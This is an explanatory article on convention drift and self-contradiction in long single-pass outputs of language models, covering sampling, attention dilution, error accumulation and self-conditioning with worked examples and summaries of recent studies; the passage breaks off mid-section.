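# Convention drift and self-contradiction in long outputs of language models

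## What convention drift is and how a long output is written

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models now write stories, reports and whole programs in answer to a single request, and texts that long depend on many choices that the model makes early and then has to keep. Some of these choices could have been different, such as the spelling of a character's name, the use of miles or kilometres, or the tense in which a narrator speaks. A choice of this kind is a convention, and convention drift is a later departure from it within the same output. A related problem is self-contradiction, in which one output contains two statements that cannot both be true.

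Suppose a user asks for a small web application and the model writes it in nine files. The first file defines the record that the server keeps for each user, which includes a field named `user_id`. The ninth file, a script that runs in the browser, reads `userId`. Programmers use both spellings, the first mostly in Python and databases and the second mostly in JavaScript, so a reviewer who opened either file alone would find nothing wrong. But the record has no `userId` field, and JavaScript returns `undefined` for a missing field instead of stopping with an error, so the first visible symptom may be an empty profile page.

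Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, catalogue faults of this kind and give `user_name` and `username` as an example. They describe such code as locally valid but globally incoherent, and say it breaks the rule that a module must supply every field that another module reads from it. Either spelling satisfies this rule if both modules use it, so changing the first file would repair the program just as well as changing the ninth.

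### One token at a time

Models read and write text in units called tokens. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token can be a single character or a whole word, long words break into several tokens, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. The name `user_id` might take two tokens, `user` and `_id`.

To write each token, the model uses its context, which is all the text available to it at that point: the user's request, any reasoning or plan it has already written, and the output so far. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The software adds that token to the end of the context, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it.

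Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, a study of contradictions in long generated fiction, used sampling settings that they describe as common in practice. Under these settings, a slip in spelling is seldom due to chance alone, because the model's prediction must already have moved some way towards the wrong form. Suppose that, in the ninth file, the model has just written `user` and gives `_id` a probability of 97% and `Id` a probability of 3%. One of the settings is a temperature of 0.7, which raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results. That cuts the 3% to about 0.7%. Another is a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%. `_id` reaches that mark alone, so `Id` is dropped. If these are the only two candidates, `Id` can appear only where the model gave it more than about 11% to begin with, and there it has at least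 a one in twenty chance of being chosen.

The model connects that prediction to the first file through attention, the operation by which it weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It forms a list of numbers for the current position (the query) and compares it with another list for each earlier token (the key), which gives each earlier token a score. It then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The model mixes the information it holds about the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights, and it repeats the operation many times, both in parallel and in successive layers. If `user_id` in the first file receives a high weight while the model writes the ninth, the model can become more likely to use the old spelling again. But because the weights add up to one, any weight on new passages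 leaves less for the old ones, an effect known as attention dilution.

Each cycle only adds a token to the end of the text. A single-pass output is a text that a model generates in this way from start to end, with no revision or outside feedback. Once the model has written `userId` in the ninth file, it can add a comment about the mismatch with the first file, or a function that converts one spelling into the other, but it cannot change the first file or delete what it has just written. The context now contains both spellings, and this inconsistency can lead to more errors through self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones.

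Reasoning before the answer helps by letting the model choose a spelling before it writes any files. But that reasoning is part of the same stream, so it can't be changed once written either, and the files that follow can depart from it. A coding agent that reopens its files to edit them, or runs the program and reads the error messages, is no longer writing in a single pass.

Some models generate tokens in parallel rather than strictly from left to right. DiffusionGemma, an open-weights model from Google DeepMind, does this in blocks of 256 tokens, with attention that runs in both directions, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. Two uses of a name inside one block can therefore influence each other, but the first and ninth files of a program will usually be many blocks apart.

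### Four things an output can break

The clash between `user_id` and `userId` is a broken convention, though neither spelling is wrong in itself. The second becomes a mistake only because other text relies on the first, and how bad it is depends on how much relies on it. If the ninth file had read `user_id` correctly from the record and merely stored it in a local variable named `userId`, the program would run, and the inconsistency would only slightly annoy a later reader.

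Stated facts differ from conventions because they can be false. If a comment in the first file gives the length of a login session as 30 minutes and the help text in the seventh gives it as 60, at least one is wrong about the program, even if no other line depends on either. The error need not be in the later file. Li and colleagues give an example from a generated hospital story, in which the name on the patient's file is Michael Johnson and the name on the identity card the patient hands over is Robert Wilson.

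Li and colleagues sort errors in fiction into five categories with 19 subtypes. They don't distinguish conventions from facts, but most of their subtypes fit one or the other. Nomenclature confusions, perspective confusions and style shifts are mainly broken conventions, while appearance mismatches and contradictions of date or duration are broken facts. The rules of an invented world are harder to classify. An author can choose whether a magician loses a memory by using magic, but once the story has stated the rule, it is also a fact of that world.

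A plan is the third thing that an output can break. For example, a model might say that the fifth file will hold the tests and then put the page layout there. This is an error if something relies on the plan, such as a table of contents for readers or a script that looks for the tests in the fifth file. Otherwise, the change may improve the program if the plan was poor. The closest match in Li and colleagues' taxonomy is the abandoned plot element, which a story introduces and never returns to.

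An instruction, by contrast, comes from outside the output. If the user had asked for names in the style of `userId` throughout, and all nine files had `user_id`, the program would be consistent but wrong in every file. Under the same instruction, the ninth file's `userId` in the running example would be the only correct spelling, but it would still break the program. Breaking an instruction is an error whether or not any later text depends on it. A checker that only compares parts of an output with each other can't detect this error, because the instruction is in the request.

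### Deliberate changes, and answers that merely differ

Deliberate departures from a convention are not drift. A novelist may use a narrator who lies, and a programmer may rename a field from `user_id` to `userId` in a program's second version, announce the change in a comment and convert the old records. A workable test is whether the text itself announces the change, explains it or gives it a purpose later. The test is usually easy to apply to code, because a reader can check whether a conversion exists.

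Contradictions are harder to identify in fiction. In one error that Li and colleagues give as an example, Sarah, a student known throughout her school as extremely shy, stands up and loudly tells the class how amazing she is. Her classmates are "completely surprised by this unexpected behavior", so a generous reader could take the scene for a turning point. But the passage gives no cause for the change, which counts against that reading. The two names in the hospital story could likewise be a clue in a thriller about a stolen identity, if any character noticed them. Any count of contradictions in fiction depends on judgments like these, and careful readers will sometimes disagree about them.

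Inconsistency within one output also differs from disagreement between two outputs. If a user sends the same request twice, the model may write `user_id` throughout one program and `userId` throughout the other. Both programs work, and the names differ only because both were probable choices and sampling picked a different one each time. The first program was not in the model's context when it wrote the second. Within a single output, the earlier choice normally is in the context, so drift is a failure to use available information rather than ignorance or ordinary sampling variation.

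### How a small error rate adds up

Let *e* be the probability that any one use of a name breaks the convention, and let *N* be the number of uses. If *e* is the same for every use and the uses are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is (1 − *e*)^*N*, and the expected number of breaks is *N* × *e*. With *e* = 0.001 and *N* = 500, the expected number of breaks is 0.5 per output. About 61% of outputs contain no breaks, about 30% contain exactly one, and about 9% contain two or more.

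So a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 still breaks the convention at least once in well over a third of such programs. To keep 99% of them free of breaks, it would have to err less than once in about 50,000 uses. Real programs also have many conventions. With twenty conventions used 500 times each, a program has 10,000 uses, and at the same *e* of 1 in 1,000, only about one program in 22,000 would have no breaks.

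Both figures depend on the assumptions, but only the 61% of clean outputs requires breaks to be independent. The expected number of breaks is the same however they cluster, because averages add. Suppose that breaks come in runs of ten, because a file that opens with `userId` tends to stay with it. An average of 0.5 breaks then means 0.05 runs per output, so about 95% of outputs are clean and the rest have ten or more breaks each.

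Self-conditioning, in which one break makes later breaks more likely, would raise the expected number of breaks above 0.5. If *e* is the risk at each use while the output is still clean, the 61% chance that an output has no breaks would stay the same, because self-conditioning starts only after the first break.

*e* may not be constant, either. Under the sampling settings described above, the risk would be zero at most uses and 5% or more at a few. It may also grow with distance from the first file. If it rose steadily from 0.0005 at the first use to 0.0015 at the 500th, the share of clean outputs at that point would still be about 61%. If it kept rising at the same rate, the share would fall to 22% by 1,000 uses, compared with 37% for a constant *e* of 0.001. Li and colleagues found that the number of errors in a story grows roughly in proportion to its length, which fits a constant average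 rate. This doesn't show whether the errors are independent, since clustered errors would give the same straight line.

### How long one output can be

The number of uses depends on the length of the output, and the limits on length are now high. OpenAI allows up to 128,000 output tokens from one of its leading models, according to the documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic sets the same maximum for a model it released in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). For some older Claude models, it allows up to 300,000 tokens through a service for jobs that need no immediate reply, according to its *Models overview*. Google has the highest limit of the three companies. Its Gemini 4 Neon, generally available since November, writes up to 65,536 tokens in one segment and can continue from there, within a limit of 1,048,576 tokens that input and output share, according to Google Cloud's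 *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

By Google's rule of thumb, 128,000 tokens are between 77,000 and 102,000 English words, the length of a full novel. The text a reader sees may be much shorter, because the model's reasoning can count towards the limit, as Google Cloud states for Gemini 4 Neon. Even so, the limits far exceed the lengths researchers have usually studied. Li and colleagues asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, about a tenth of what 128,000 tokens could hold.

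If `user_id` appears once in every 256 tokens, an output of 128,000 tokens uses it 500 times, the same *N* as in the calculation above. An output of 1,048,576 tokens would use it about 4,100 times. With *e* still at 0.001, fewer than 2% of outputs that long would keep to one spelling throughout.

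## How an early choice loses influence as the text grows

The calculations above either held the error rate *e* constant or let it rise with distance from the first file, without giving a reason for the rise. Attention dilution is one possible reason. In symbols, the rule that turns scores into attention weights, known as softmax, gives token *j* in a context of *n* tokens the weight

*a*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)]

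If all the attention scores are equal, each of the *n* tokens in the context gets a weight of 1/*n*, and a passage of *P* tokens followed by *i* others gets *P*/(*P* + *i*) of the attention. A 50-token definition of the user record in the first file would then get 10% of the attention when the context is 500 tokens long, and 0.25% when it has grown to 20,000.

Real scores are far from equal, and because of the exponential, a small lead in score produces a much larger share of attention. If each token of the definition scores *d* above all the others, the definition's share becomes *P*e^*d*/(*P*e^*d* + *i*). To keep its 10%, the definition needs a lead of about 3.8 in a context of 20,000 tokens and about 7.7 in a context of a million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the length, so a trained model could keep attending to an early passage even as the text grows very long.

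*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if attention scores stay within fixed limits, every item's share of attention must eventually shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of items. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) shows that a passage's share can't exceed *P*e^Δ/(*P* + *i*), where *P* is the passage's length in tokens, *i* is the number of other tokens in the context, and Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores at the current position. But in the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model, the typical gap was 17 or 18, which makes e^Δ more than ten million. For a definition of 50 tokens, this ceiling would stay above 100% until the context had passed 500 million tokens. The proofs therefore don't limit an early passage's share in outputs of the lengths models write today, and whether the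 passage loses influence in them has to be measured.

### Two prompts with the same continuation

Xiang took two prompts that differ in a known way, such as one beginning "It was raining in Paris today" and another beginning "It was snowing in Paris today", and followed both with the same human-written passage. Xiang then compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each position in each layer. Because the passage is identical, any remaining difference must come from the prompt. If the model had continued each prompt freely, it would have written two different texts, and any later difference in its hidden states might only have reflected the different text.

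The main experiment used 400 pairs of prompts, 100 for each of four kinds of difference: one changed word, a paraphrase, a translation into French, and two unrelated sentences. Xiang ran each pair with eight passages and kept the part of the difference common to all eight. The measurements extended to about 1,000 tokens after the prompt in the Pythia models and about 2,000 in the Qwen models.

The difference shrank roughly as *t*^−α, where *t* is the distance from the prompt. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. At α = 0.6, about a quarter of the difference remains at ten times the distance, and about 6% remains at a hundred times. If attention were uniform and nothing else carried the prompt forward, α would approach 1, and a tenth would remain at ten times the distance.

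A bigger change to the prompt has a bigger effect, but the effect fades at about the same rate. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, α was 0.69 for one changed word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The effect of paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, with an α of 0.59.

A prompt can affect a later position by two paths. On the direct path, the model attends to the prompt itself. On the relay path, it attends to later tokens whose hidden states already contain information from the prompt. In untrained networks with random weights, relay made up 73–97% of the late difference from the second layer on, and it barely faded in the deeper layers. Training weakens relay, so the prompt's influence fades faster in trained models (α of 0.55 to 0.7) than in untrained ones (0.2 to 0.5). In the fully trained Pythia-160m, the two paths partly cancel each other, and Xiang considers only their sum reliable.

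Xiang also proved that, under mild conditions on the network, the difference in the last layer is at most *C* × *P* × (*L* + ln *t*)^(*L*−1)/*t*, where *L* is the number of layers. The 1/*t* comes from dilution, and each round of relay adds at most one factor of the logarithm. So if the text written so far is held fixed, the prompt's effect on the next token must eventually vanish. But the constant *C* contains the same huge exponential as the ceiling above, and the bound is uninformative at every length Xiang measured in trained models. The exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 come only from measurement.

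### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the text grew, adding *s* × ln(*n*/*P*) to each. At full strength (*s* = 1), this multiplies each prompt token's weight by *n*/*P* before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If attention were otherwise uniform, the prompt would then keep about half of it, however long the text became.

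In a late layer of the trained Pythia-160m, the full boost lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. A boost half as strong lowered α to 0.48 and raised perplexity by only 2.6%. As a control, Xiang gave the full boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the passage, which lowered α only to 0.53. This is good evidence that dilution is necessary for the fading in this model. A version tuned separately for each attention head stopped the fading, but it raised perplexity by at least 140%, so the network was no longer working normally.

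The boost also changed behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and made it write 2,048 tokens. With the boost at half strength, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%, but the share of outputs that discussed the instruction in their second half also rose, from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Some of this discussion was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. A constant boost of the same average size worked equally well and led to less discussion of the instruction, which suggests that the improvement came from more attention to the instruction in general, not from a correction that grows with length.

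All of these models are small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts are short compared with an output of 128,000 tokens, so extending the curve that far would be risky. In most layers of the Qwen models, the fading slowed towards 2,000 tokens, which Xiang could only partly explain. If it kept slowing, early text would keep more influence than α = 0.6 implies. The study also concerns prompts, whereas the model itself writes a convention such as `user_id`, often in the middle of an output.

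### From hidden states to words

A difference in hidden states matters to a reader only if it changes what the model writes. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured how the prompt affects output probabilities. They had Llama-3.1-8B write the first 100 tokens of poems on 1,089 animal topics, then computed the probability of the same tokens after a prompt that asked for a rating of the poem instead. According to their fitted curve, the average change in a token's probability fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth. Rewording the request to write a poem changed the probabilities much less. In three of the five models they tested, the effects of these two prompt changes converged as the poem went on. In the other two they did not, so some of the prompt's influence may last.

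One experiment gives reason to doubt that an early choice in the output loses influence evenly as the text grows. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason before they answer. These models tend to reason at length if their first word is "Okay" or "Alright", and briefly if it is "First" or "To". The researchers took existing reasoning texts, changed only the first token, kept the next 199, and let the model continue. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing a long-reasoning opener with "To" cut the average remaining reasoning on school mathematics problems from 1,461 tokens to 419.

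At most positions the first token made almost no difference to the prediction. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69–82% of the total effect. When Liu and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the first token at the sensitive positions, the difference in length between outputs starting with "First" and those starting with "Okay" shrank by 51–96%. Blocking attention to the first token at every third position covered more of the text but reduced the gap less.

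So an early choice can have little influence on average and still decide the outcome at a few points. For a field name, the critical point comes after the model has written `user` and must choose between `_id` and `Id`. An average over all positions, such as Xiang's α, could fall far while the influence at that point stayed strong. But 200 tokens is a short distance, and the length of reasoning is a different kind of choice from a name.

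### Attention decay in dialogues

Before these measurements, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had proposed in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that chatbots drift because their attention to early text decays. They gave two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B different system prompts, which are standing instructions at the start of a dialogue, and let them talk to each other. In each round they put a test question to one copy and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed its instruction. Across 200 conversations, adherence declined markedly within eight rounds. The tested copy even began to follow the other copy's instruction, which had influenced much of the recent text.

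Li and colleagues then tracked the share of attention on the system prompt in a smaller model of the same family. The share stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They pointed out that simple dilution would instead lower the share smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. They gave a geometric explanation based on a simplified model, in which generated tokens stay within the narrow range of directions set up by the prompt, while another speaker's words widen that range. They also noted that a model continuing its own text is equivalent to a chatbot in the middle of a single turn.

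If this held generally, a single-pass output would be largely protected from dilution, but the evidence for it is thin. The published curve shows one attention head in 12 conversations, in a model with a context limit of only 4,096 tokens. In a preliminary run, Xiang found that α was about the same (within 0.1) whether a human or the model had written the continuation. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's own text preserves the prompt's influence.

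As a remedy, Li and colleagues proposed split-softmax, a forerunner of Xiang's boost. It raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π<sup>*k*</sup>, with *k* between 0 and 1. At *k* = 0.9, a share of 1% becomes 1.6%. Smaller values of *k* kept the chatbot closer to its instruction but lowered its score on a general knowledge test.

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift in dialogues levels off in both artificial rewriting tasks and more realistic conversations, and that reminders can change the level at which it settles.

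### Why attention weights can mislead

Attention weights do not directly measure how much an early passage still matters. One reason is the attention sink, a token that receives a very large weight although it carries little information. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token often receives the highest weight in 98% of the attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Liu, Chen and Wang (2026) describe in *SINKTRACK* how attention to most of the early tokens decays as a text grows, while the first token keeps a high share throughout.

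If the sink takes 60% of the attention and all other tokens share the rest evenly, the share going to a 50-token rule near the start falls from 4% to 0.1% as the context grows from 500 tokens to 20,000. A measurement that counted the sink as part of the early text would still show a share above 60%. Li and colleagues summed the weights from the first token of the system prompt onwards, so a sink could explain part of their plateau, but not the drops between turns.

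Researchers don't fully agree on what attention sinks do. *Contribution Weights* (2026) indicates that a sink's contribution opposes that of ordinary tokens and so suppresses weak signals. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that a sink can also broadcast shared information to every position, and shows this in a small network trained on a task that requires it. In either case, a token's attention weight is a poor measure of how much of its content reaches the next prediction.

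Xiang had the same problem. Raw attention on the prompt predicted α only during a short period early in training. Before that period it did not capture the relay path, and afterwards sinks dominated the weights. In Pythia-160m, however, the fading began before sinks formed, so sinks are not what starts it.

The weakness shows up again in an attempt to build a warning signal. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Fatigue Index" that combines three quantities computed at every token: the last layer's attention to the prompt, the distance of the current hidden state from the one at the end of the prompt, and the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over many tokens. Low attention, a large distance, and an entropy outside a fixed range all raise the index. Attention has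 the largest weight, at 40%.

Marwah and colleagues tested how well each signal picked out badly repetitive outputs. They used AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. The combined index scored 0.976 and entropy alone scored 0.954. Low attention to the prompt scored 0.307, worse than guessing, because the badly repetitive output had more attention on the prompt in about 69% of such pairs. The outputs were at most 120 tokens long. Marwah and colleagues say they validated the index for repetition and not for departures from instructions, so it has not yet been shown to detect convention drift.

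### Length and competition

Attention in the right heads can indicate how well a model retrieves earlier text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and then asked for the code. Liu picked the eight heads that attended most to this sentence in a short context and tracked their attention to it as the surrounding text changed. Across five small models, this attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how well the model predicted the code, while context length explained 2–8%.

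The content of the context mattered far more than its length. With neutral filler such as random words, Qwen2.5-1.5B still found the code at least 96% of the time in a context of 32,000 tokens. When the filler was instead sentences of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, a single rival code reduced the probability of the right one to about a quarter of its value in a short context. Part of that loss was unavoidable because nothing in the text showed which of the two codes was meant, but a perfect reader would still have given the right code a probability of one half.

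These results count against the idea that every added token weakens everything before it. In the contexts without a rival, the losses were small, and attention explained little of their variation. However, *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy in mathematics, question answering and coding fell as inputs grew, even when the researchers masked the irrelevant tokens so that the model could not attend to them. If that is right, some of the harm from length does not come from dilution. Liu disputes the method. In the code test, masking the filler at 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it at all, so the loss may come from the unnatural gap in positions that masking creates. But Liu also found that padding with blank space hurt one model on a knowledge test, and accepts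 that length may still matter for reasoning.

### Repeated names and rules stated once

None of these studies tracked a convention that a model set partway through its own output, so applying their results to conventions is an inference. Each correct use of a convention adds another copy of it to the context. If the two tokens of `user_id` appear once in every 256 tokens, they make up about 0.8% of the text at any length, and the latest copy is never far away. If attention were uniform, a 50-token rule stated once would receive more of it than the name until the context reached 6,400 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the rule would receive a twentieth as much as the name. A rule stated once should therefore lose influence as the text grows, unlike a name in constant use.

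In Xiang's tests of free generation, a simple classifier tried to tell from the model's text which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, it could no longer do so if the prompts differed only in a single detail, only in phrasing, or only in genre. If they differed in language, it was still right more than 80% of the time. But when both prompts were followed by the same text, the effect of the prompt's language on the model's internal state faded about as fast as the effect of a single word. Language persists in free generation because each sentence the model writes in French, for example, makes the next one more likely to be in French.

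Some evidence also comes from model behaviour. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports that when models had to carry out a task and follow a formatting rule at the same time, they most often dropped rules that called for an action at the end of the response. In one model, compliance with a rule about how to end the response fell by 50%. With a rule of this kind, the response contains no earlier examples of the model following it. The model also has only one chance to comply, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

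Liu's neutral filler is the best counterexample, since a sentence stated once kept almost all its influence across 32,000 tokens. But the question at the end repeated the sentence word for word up to the code itself, which makes a high attention score easy to reach. Liu cites earlier work which found that retrieval worsens faster with length when the question and the statement share no words. Conventions also differ in how closely later text resembles the text that established them. When a model has just written `user`, the current text closely resembles every earlier place where `user_id` appeared. If a story has stated once that magic takes a memory from the magician, a scene many chapters later in which the magician lights a fire may share no words with that rule, and nobody asks the model what the rule was. Rules without such a cue should lose the most influence with distance.

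A model can also copy its own mistakes. If it writes `userId` in the ninth file, that spelling competes with the correct one, much like the second code for the river, and it is closer to the next use than any correct copy in the earlier files.

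## How a slip happens and leads to more slips

After the model writes `user` in the ninth file, both the earlier files and its training influence what comes next. The model learned from its training data that JavaScript programmers usually choose `userId`, and in this file that habit conflicts with the convention in the context.

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) measured naming styles in GitHub projects started in September 2025. In projects with signs of language-model use, the `user_id` style had an 80% share in Python and the `userId` style had an 84% share in JavaScript, compared with 73% and 81% in the other projects. The comparison can't show that models caused the difference, but it fits the idea that models reinforce whichever style is already common in each language. This tendency can also make models less likely to follow a direct request. *Beyond Correctness*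 (2024) tested 15 models and found that they often had difficulty following instructions to use a style that was unusual in their training data.

As a rough illustration, suppose habit alone favours `userId` by 9 to 1 in JavaScript, and the context favours `user_id` by 441 to 1. If the two influences multiply, the odds are 49 to 1 for `user_id`, so `userId` has a probability of 2%. In a Python file, where habit might favour `user_id` by 9 to 1, the same context would give `userId` a probability of only about 0.025%. The risk of a slip would be about 80 times as high in the JavaScript file as in the Python file.

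### What temperature does to a 2% alternative

Whether the model writes the 2% alternative depends on the sampling settings. The table shows the effect of temperature when there are only two candidates. The third column assumes that the alternative has the same 2% probability at each of 500 uses.

| Temperature | Chance of a 2% alternative | Expected slips in 500 uses | Chance of a 60% alternative |
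|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the most likely token) | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 1.9 | 64% |
| 1 | 2% | 10 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 35 | 57% |

These figures leave out the top-p setting described earlier, which at 0.95 would remove the 2% alternative. Lowering the temperature helps only while the right spelling is more likely than the wrong one. If the wrong spelling has reached 60%, a lower temperature makes the error more likely, and at temperature 0 the error is certain. Errors at temperature 0 therefore can't be due to chance in sampling.

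### A slip as evidence

Once the model has written `userId`, that spelling is part of the context and counts as evidence of how this program names the field. Models learn to treat repetition this way because human text is repetitive. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the more often a word has occurred in a passage of English Wikipedia, the more likely it is to occur again. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that a token's probability rises almost steadily with the number of earlier repetitions, including in text the model wrote itself.

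A simple counting model gives a sense of the size of the effect. It is an illustration and not a measurement. Let *n* be the number of times `user_id` appears in the context and *m* the number of times `userId` does, and give `userId` an extra weight of 0.1 for habit. The chance that the next use is `userId` is then

(*m* + 0.1) / (*n* + *m* + 0.1)

After 10 uses of `user_id` and no slips, the risk of a slip at the next use is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. After one slip it is 1.1/11.1, or about 10%. After 50 correct uses, the risk is about 0.2% before a slip and 2% after it. A slip multiplies the risk by about ten in both cases, but in a program with 500 uses, a slip at the 11th use leads to nearly 50 more on average, while a slip at the 51st leads to about 10. After the early slip, the model would have to write `user_id` another 99 times in a row to bring the risk back to 1%.

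Statisticians use the same kind of formula to estimate the bias of a coin, by adding the observed numbers of heads and tails to a pair of starting weights. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) applies it to language models and describes a case in which three examples with swapped labels almost reverse a learned preference. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula's predictions with those of several open models. All the models started with a preference for heads. Those without instruction training mostly kept to 60–80% heads even when the prompt stated a different bias. A list of actual flips influenced them more than the statement did. As few as three flips improved their predictions markedly, although even 100 did not remove the error completely. By analogy, repeated uses of a name may influence a model more than a comment that states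 the naming rule.

The formula fitted better when Gupta and colleagues let older flips count for less than recent ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites earlier findings that models weight evidence by its position in the context. If each new use reduced the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, the risk of another slip after 50 correct uses and one slip would be about 10% instead of 2%, and it would fall faster if the next uses were correct.

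### Self-conditioning in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors cause new ones. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the user named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total, without writing any reasoning. The study scored each update separately, so a correct addition to a wrong earlier total still counted as correct. Any fall in this score therefore reflects new errors, not old ones carried forward.

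All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The accuracy of single updates also fell as the conversation went on, even at temperature 0. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so neither operation was hard by itself.

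A growing context could explain the fall, for example through attention dilution. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which suggests that length contributes. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further even though the number of turns was the same, an effect called self-conditioning.

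Larger models lost less accuracy over many turns, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same root as learning from examples in a prompt, so a model that is better at continuing patterns will also be better at continuing a pattern of mistakes.

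Thinking models, which reason in writing before each reply, gave a different result. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, may make models less inclined to continue whatever is in the context, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

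They also tried two remedies. The first, asking the model to recheck its previous total at every turn, helped Gemma 3 initially, but the extra text filled the context sooner and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and often made mistakes in the check itself. The second, a sliding window that keeps only the most recent turns, worked better. It helped Gemma 3 12B last longer, and smaller windows helped more. But it works only because the next total depends on just the previous total and the new word. If a model were writing a program, a sliding window would remove the first file, which sets the convention.

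Writing one continuous text differs from this task in other ways too. A thinking model can reason again before every total, but when it writes a program in a single pass, it typically reasons only once, before the first file. A wrong spelling of a name is also the same each time, so the model can simply copy it, which it could not do with the wrong totals because they varied. On the other hand, the model only has to copy a name, and many correct copies remain in the context, whereas every total requires new arithmetic. The experiment is good evidence that errors in the context can cause more errors, but its accuracy figures do not apply to names in a program or facts in a story.

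### When thinking does not help

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models hard problems together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, one wrong solution reduced the score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, from 52% to 19%. GPT-5 fell from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%, but with so few problems, these smaller drops may be partly noise. Most models still did worse when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle, the models' new answers also resembled the wrong one in structure.

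The two results are compatible if thinking helps mainly by letting a model ignore its earlier answers. The Qwen3 models did not refer back to the old totals, while Cheng and colleagues made their models examine the wrong solution. A model writing the ninth file can't ignore the first eight, because they contain the convention it has to follow.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in a conversation rose from one to five. Models also tended to reuse a correct solution from the context when other solutions were possible. This suggests that models tend to copy both correct and incorrect material, which spreads a slip but also keeps a convention in place while the context contains no slips.

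### A counter that does not recover

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts of a long task separately. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one per message, with thinking turned off and at temperature 0. For each record, it had to write a counter, copy a code in capital letters, add two numbers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its earlier answers stayed in the context.

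The counter was right in all 8,000 lines. Errors in local processing (getting the code and the sum right) stayed roughly stable at 4 or 5 per 1,000 steps. First errors in duplicate recognition rose from 1.9 per 1,000 steps before step 200 to 11 per 1,000 after it. A second machine gave almost the same result.

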